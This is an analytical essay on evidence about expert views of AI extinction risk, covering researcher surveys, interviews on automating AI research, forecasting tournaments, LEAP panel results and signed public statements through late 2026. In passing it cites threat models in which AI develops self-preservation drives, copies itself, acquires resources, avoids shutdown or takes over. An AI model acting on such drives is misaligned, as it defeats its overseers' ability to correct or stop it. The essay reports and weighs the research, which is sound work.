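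Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more. Some of the others may have known the idea under a different name, since 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems. Even so, many people who build AI appear not to have studied the main argument for thinking it could escape human control.

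### Does knowledge raise concern?

People who knew the safety terms were generally more worried. One term was scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

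But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern even if the reading changed nobody's mind. People who know a lot about astrology are more likely than average to believe in it, and we don't conclude that other people's doubts come from ignorance. People who know a lot about immunology are more likely to trust vaccines, but there we do think the knowledge matters. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these cases AI safety resembles.

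The numbers in Field's survey are also small. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. The sample included roughly ten safety researchers, who overwhelmingly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off and probably made up a large part of those familiar with the term. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar people who don't work on safety would be more informative.

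Larger surveys show a similar link but don't explain it either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say of a related comparison that people may think more about the subject because they are concerned. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that undergraduates who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they had chosen to take the class and may already have been more concerned.

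A better test is to give people new information and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even strongly contrasting readings produced similar responses. This is evidence against the idea that most sceptics simply need to hear the arguments, but it is weak because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, roughly 22 per reading, and nobody spent more than a few minutes on it.

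An event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. A moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and the moderator polled the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

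This is reasonable evidence that hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The experts' answers also suggest that concern doesn't steadily rise with knowledge, perhaps because they had already heard both the arguments and the replies. However, ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

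Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. The same may not be true of the general public, because everyone in the audience had chosen to attend. People who know little about AI risk but still go out to hear about the end of humanity are probably more worried than most people who know little, and this could hide even a strong link between knowledge and concern.

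Both explanations are probably partly right. Selection seems the safer explanation for most of the gap between safety specialists and other researchers, since the only randomised test found no clear effect and the largest shift followed a talk by a committed advocate. A much better experiment would give a random half of several thousand AI researchers the strongest arguments on both sides, then ask everyone for an estimate some months later. Even if the arguments raised estimates, we would still have to judge whether they were good arguments.

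### Interviews about AI that improves AI

Questionnaires rarely record people's reasons. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about AI systems that do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). If such systems could design better successors, and those successors could do the same even faster, the result might be an "intelligence explosion" that no longer needed human help.

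Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of their reasons had to do with speed. Eighteen researchers said it would make all the other dangers worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead that nobody else could close.

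This is very different from the UCL survey, in which only 1.6% of answers named the speed of development. The difference probably comes more from the two methods than from any change of opinion between 2024 and 2025. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven had written papers on the subject, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or referrals. The interviewers asked for referrals to people who might disagree, but nearly all their questions were about automated research. Late in the interview they asked how worrying it was compared with other risks from AI, and people are more likely to call a danger serious when they have just discussed it for half an hour.

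The reasons are therefore more useful than the count of 20, and Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power is limited. Participants could worry about automated research without expecting such growth.

The sharpest division was between the leading AI companies and the universities. Seven participants worked at one of these companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while the academics more often saw major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with original ideas. Company researchers also said they discussed the subject regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders. One PhD student said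 that an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

This difference has several possible explanations. Researchers at the companies have watched the technology improve from the inside, and one recalled that past arguments that progress would slow "just turned out to be false." But people who expect dramatic progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics also have an incentive to criticize. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

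The split doesn't seem to extend to the probability of extinction. Academic and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In the UCL survey, about the same share of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry, and researchers at firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about the risks of AI. One reason may be that "industry" in those surveys covers every kind of firm, whereas Field and colleagues compared academics with people at only five companies. Another is that the interviewees disagreed mainly about how soon and how quickly AI will improve itself, and people can disagree about that while giving the same probability of disaster.

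Participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crosses them. Others thought such limits would be too hard to define or enforce. One former company researcher said that limits set too early could hold back beneficial work, and limits set too late would be useless. Several sceptics preferred rules requiring companies to report their progress, partly because many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. Better forecasts would help with the timing, but people would still have to decide whether they would rather risk acting too early or too late.

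### Surveys of people who are already worried

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's, and the highest was 95%.

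The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might end or disempower humanity. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that the future might not be bad even then. Another didn't consider humanity disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

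| Group | Cause and time limit in the question | Median for extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI, no time limit | 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | AI, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded"; no time limit | 40–60% |
| The same audience after the talk | The same | 60–80% |

Differences in wording and date could explain some of these gaps, but the choice of respondents alone could produce very large ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one respondent in ten, or about 270 people, gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the summit's organisers had drawn all 59 of their respondents from this group, the median would have been at least 25%. A high median therefore doesn't show that safety leaders know more about the danger than other researchers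 do, though they may well know more.

The Harvard poll is an even clearer case of an unrepresentative sample. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls using the same sentence, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but it is hard to believe it shifted that much. People who attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of Harvard or of the wider public.

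Selection can also remove sceptics from a survey. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation from AI Impacts after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Such cases may be rare, since AI Impacts found that few people left after looking at the questions.

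The summit's organisers also asked which problems should receive more of the field's money and effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favoured putting less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned the other way. So even in a group that rates the danger very high, many think the human misuse of AI to gain power deserves more attention. They may not think it is the more likely route to disaster, since the question was about where extra resources should go, and at least one respondent favoured problems that seemed neglected. Several widely read memos at the summit had also argued for giving priority to preventing such seizures of power, and some people answered the survey after reading them.

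## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past forecasts

A superforecaster is someone whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found the first superforecasters by running tournaments with questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Most superforecasters know less about AI than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but they have a track record in forecasting, which few of those researchers have.

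In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely various disasters were, and offered them money to persuade one another.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions online and revised their answers. Next, the institute merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

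Everyone estimated the chance of extinction from AI and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left, and a catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Neither definition covers permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question included.

The institute paid prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful, and set money aside for accurate answers to questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Because a bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, it used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and scored better the closer they came. In a separate experiment on short-run questions, members of the public were about as accurate with reciprocal scoring as with payment for accuracy, and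 more accurate than with no payment.

### The estimates, and how little they moved

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The median was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

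The groups were small, so their medians are uncertain. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* illustrates this with 95% confidence intervals for each group's median forecast of extinction from any cause. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for experts on particular risks and five times for the general specialists. Individual answers varied far more, and some superforecasters differed from others by many orders of magnitude.

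Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply exaggerate every small probability. For these causes, unlike for AI, they had a long natural record to work from.

Four months of argument changed few minds. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger is cautious about even this convergence, because people may have been reacting to news about AI at the time. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the earlier and later medians cover somewhat different groups.

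Some of the arguments were unlikely to persuade anyone. Karger recalls that some experts relied on Toby Ord's published estimates, and superforecasters replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, in which people who barely knew each other wrote notes and waited days for a reply. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that people have less to fear from being wrong when nobody will find out for decades who was right, and may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

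Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which probably pushed the experts' estimates up. But Karger suspects some of the most worried experts didn't join because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

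### Eight weeks of structured debate

One possible reason for the stalemate was that participants had to cover too many subjects to examine any in depth. Scott Alexander raised this worry in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), as did other readers. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project that dealt only with AI. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

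The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the disagreement, at least among these 22 people.

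Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would lead the sceptics to raise their estimate to about 1%. But they thought it very unlikely, and on average the two sides expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Progress in many other AI capabilities mattered even less.

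The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the long run. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields; the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But they differed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

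The label "sceptic" is therefore slightly misleading, because most of these people did not claim that AI is harmless. They thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group repeatedly cited what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived.

The two sides also had different expectations of how well society would respond to the danger. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This modestly supports the dependence claim, since these three based their estimates partly on what they expected people to do.

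### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

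The AI Impacts respondents did no better on mathematics. Their combined forecast in 2023 was that AI would not have an even chance until around the middle of the century of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. They were closer on programming, giving AI at least an even chance of building a working payment website from scratch by 2028. AI agents can already do work of this kind.

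*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey of experts and superforecasters that the institute started in 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. For *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP's report on AI in science, the institute asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Aigazine reported that the experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

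| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts), made in 2022 | July 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps to | Even odds around mid-century (AI Impacts, 2023); 20% by 2030 (expert panel, 2025) | September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours of skilled human work (expert panel, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
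| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts), made in 2022 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts), made in 2022 | 0.01 million |

The last two rows show that forecasters don't underestimate every technology. They expected too much of climate technology and too little of AI.

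No single missed AI forecast proves much, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. They would be stronger still if they were independent, but one mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce nearly all of them.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change prediction, but it did not clearly beat the trend prediction.

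### Does underrating progress mean underrating danger?

Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would progress may also have underestimated the risk. If very capable AI arrives decades earlier than expected, there are more years before 2100 in which it could do harm, and less time to make it safe.

A survey after the tournament seems to support this, but the wording of its question makes the result hard to interpret. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who replied had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but gave 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The second question asked for the probability of human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, so some people may have included other causes. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100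 were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so the assumption about AGI could account for little or none of the increase.

The best direct evidence is that the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The participants most and least worried about extinction had also made unexpectedly similar forecasts about AI in the next few years, so the same events mostly surprised both groups.

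As a group, the AI experts made smaller errors about AI than the superforecasters did, and they were also more worried. They are probably the better group to trust on the speed of AI progress. But knowing how fast benchmark scores will rise is different from knowing whether a very capable system would try to kill people, whether it could, and whether anyone would stop it. The 2023 debate suggests that most of the disagreement is about those three questions.

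In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the expert panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047, so they no longer expect slower progress than the experts do.

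These changes are fairly small for such an eventful period, and the panel's estimates of disaster remain low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 for nearly the same outcome.

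The panel is a large and varied group of experts who have seen AI beat their forecasts and still think a disaster on this scale is unlikely by mid-century. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel includes many economists and policy researchers, whereas the tournament's AI experts were a small group of volunteers, many with ties to effective altruism.

The panel also has methodological problems. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes a question that asked people to choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even the slow scenario was ambitious, particularly about household robots, so respondents who expected less progress had no suitable option. This could have made the panel look more confident of progress than it was, though recent events in mathematics do not suggest that its forecasts were too bold.

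### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score. Take the probability that someone gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, another gives 3%, and in 2100 humanity is still here:

- The first forecaster scores (0.004 − 0)² = 0.000016.
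- The second scores (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009.

If extinction doesn't happen, the first forecaster wins by less than 0.001. On an ordinary question, saying 61% rather than 60% about something that doesn't happen worsens the score by about 0.012, more than ten times that margin. If extinction does happen, the second forecaster wins, with a score of 0.941 against 0.992, but no one is alive to receive the prize.

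Survival until 2100 would also be very weak evidence about which forecaster was right, since both thought it by far the most likely result. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible should then favour the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%. The evidence is weak partly because the outcome can be observed only once. If the two had instead given these probabilities for rain in a desert each day, about 114 dry days in a row would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

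Reciprocal scoring was meant to get around this problem. The 20% of participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. If skill at predicting opinions is correlated with skill at predicting the future, this favours the sceptics. But superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views, which is weak evidence that they can forecast extinction.

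More skilful forecasters won't solve the problem either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, by a margin that could easily be chance. The institute now publishes automatically updated risk forecasts by leading AI models, but these models, like the superforecasters, earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes became known.

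### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They say a probability deserves authority if it rests on a record of similar events, as an insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid strike does. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither, so they rest on personal judgment, and a forecaster's success with elections is weak evidence of good judgment about something unprecedented. Tournaments also can't identify people who overestimate very small risks, because a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses almost no points.

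Their objection is partly ethical. They hold that a democratic government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a precise number. They favour policies that would make sense across a wide range of estimates, and don't conclude that governments should ignore the danger. Narayanan does not object to expert forecasting in general, since he co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

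Karger gives much the same reply as AI Impacts, that policymakers are relying on unstated guesses anyway. This seems right, and it is a reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted.

Another reply is that we can test how well people estimate small probabilities by asking about events whose frequency we know. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. The actual figure is about one in 50,000. Experiments like this could show which ways of asking produce better estimates, though Karger accepts that extinction, which has never happened, is very different from stings that happen every year.

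In this tournament's survey of the public, college graduates' estimates fell nearly a million-fold after they saw examples of rare events. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. The tiny estimates may therefore be no more carefully considered than the large ones. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the same test on superforecasters or experts. Until somebody does, the eightfold difference between those groups deserves less attention than it gets.

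According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that events mostly happened about as often as group forecasts predicted. But the study found systematic bias in some areas where the consequences are very serious, and its questions covered events hours to years away, not most of a century away.

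Narayanan and Kapoor make a persuasive case against treating the estimates as precise. Nothing in the record of past forecasts would justify a law that makes sense if the risk is 3% but not if it is 2%. Their case is weaker if the conclusion is that the estimates should carry no weight, because a risk that careful people put anywhere between 0.1% and 20% is different from one that nobody can describe or takes seriously.

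In practice the two sides are fairly close. Karger recommends testing a decision with both the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. If the answer is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter, and if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. This is close to looking for policies that work across a range of estimates. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about three million lives in expectation at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 24 million at the experts' 3%. A cheap safety test would be worth it at either estimate. A long halt to AI development would have large downsides, which might include delayed cures for diseases, so whether it is worth it could depend on which estimate is used.

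But it might not, because people can also differ over how much risk is tolerable. One sceptic in the 2023 debate saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. Similarly, when the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

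## Signed statements and public warnings by people in the field

A signed statement records only agreement, because people who dislike the text don't sign it, whereas a questionnaire can also record the views of sceptics. A statement can show that particular well-informed people will support a claim in public, but not how common their view is.

Four statements about advanced AI have attracted wide attention since 2023. In September 2026, several researchers at leading AI companies also gave warnings in their own words, some of which included a probability.

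### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers at the time. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. CAIS confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

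The sentence contains no probability, date, cause or remedy. Researchers could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 50% by 2040 or 0.5% by 2200, and they might still disagree about which laws governments should pass.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which CAIS explained that it kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it hoped to open up discussion. A short statement suits that purpose because people with very different estimates of the risk can sign it, but this also means the list of signers doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

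CAIS noted that no leader of Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time was Yann LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic about extinction from AI.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was a broad consensus among scientists that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. FLI reported more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000.

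Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and several Nobel laureates among the signers. Other signers, such as Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had no special knowledge of AI. Anyone could sign, so the number of signatures is evidence of public support rather than of what researchers think.

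This text committed its signers to much more than the 2023 sentence did, because it names a policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 sentence, but none is among the prominent signers of this text that Hardin lists. Their positions could be consistent, since someone might consider extinction a serious danger and still oppose a prohibition, for example because they think it would hold back only the most careful developers.

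The statement calling for superintelligence not to be built for now does not mention extinction. According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the introduction does, but as the last item in a list of worries that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Someone worried mainly about jobs could have signed.

Supporters also described the proposal differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "experts want to ban it." How much these descriptions differ in practice depends on how hard the conditions are to meet, and the text doesn't define what share of scientists would amount to a consensus. If scientists remain as divided as they appear in the surveys, the prohibition could last for decades.

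Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone in FLI's poll except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. In the same poll, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

### Company employees ask for a way to slow down, July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said AI could greatly improve the future, but progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI automates AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026)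 reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the total had passed 1,300 by early September.

These signers know the most advanced systems well, so their signatures are stronger evidence than most of the 50,000 on FLI's list. But they did not mention extinction, and they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) calls the language "slightly vague" in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

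People have given conflicting accounts of what the signers wanted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." Samuel Marks, a signer who leads a safety team at Anthropic, later wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, was more cautious. He signed because the statement would help people see that others also thought coordination might become necessary.

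The more than 1,300 insiders who signed the letter want the option to slow AI development. People who don't want a slowdown now could also sign, so it would be wrong to report the letter as a call for one. We don't know how many of the signers' colleagues read it and decided not to sign.

### A statement against one company, November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first." They accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to gain money and power, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company." About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks,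 2026, *AISN #86*).

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, observes that the signers rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI takeover, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey.

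The wording made this possible, because the signers say only that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control and don't have to believe the warning themselves. The complaint about politics can also be read in different ways. The signers accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which opponents of regulation can take to mean that the company wants too much of it. Yet Constantin reports that CAIS, in its own announcement, accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has critics on several sides, but almost no evidence of how many experts expect AI to destroy humanity.

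### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives." He gave no probability. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out, he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to develop such systems.

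Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, so it matters that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied with his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." His warning was about future systems. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how AI might wipe people out.

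Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps "in the next few years." He said more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so if Marks is right, the difference by seniority may be specific to companies developing AI, or fairly new.

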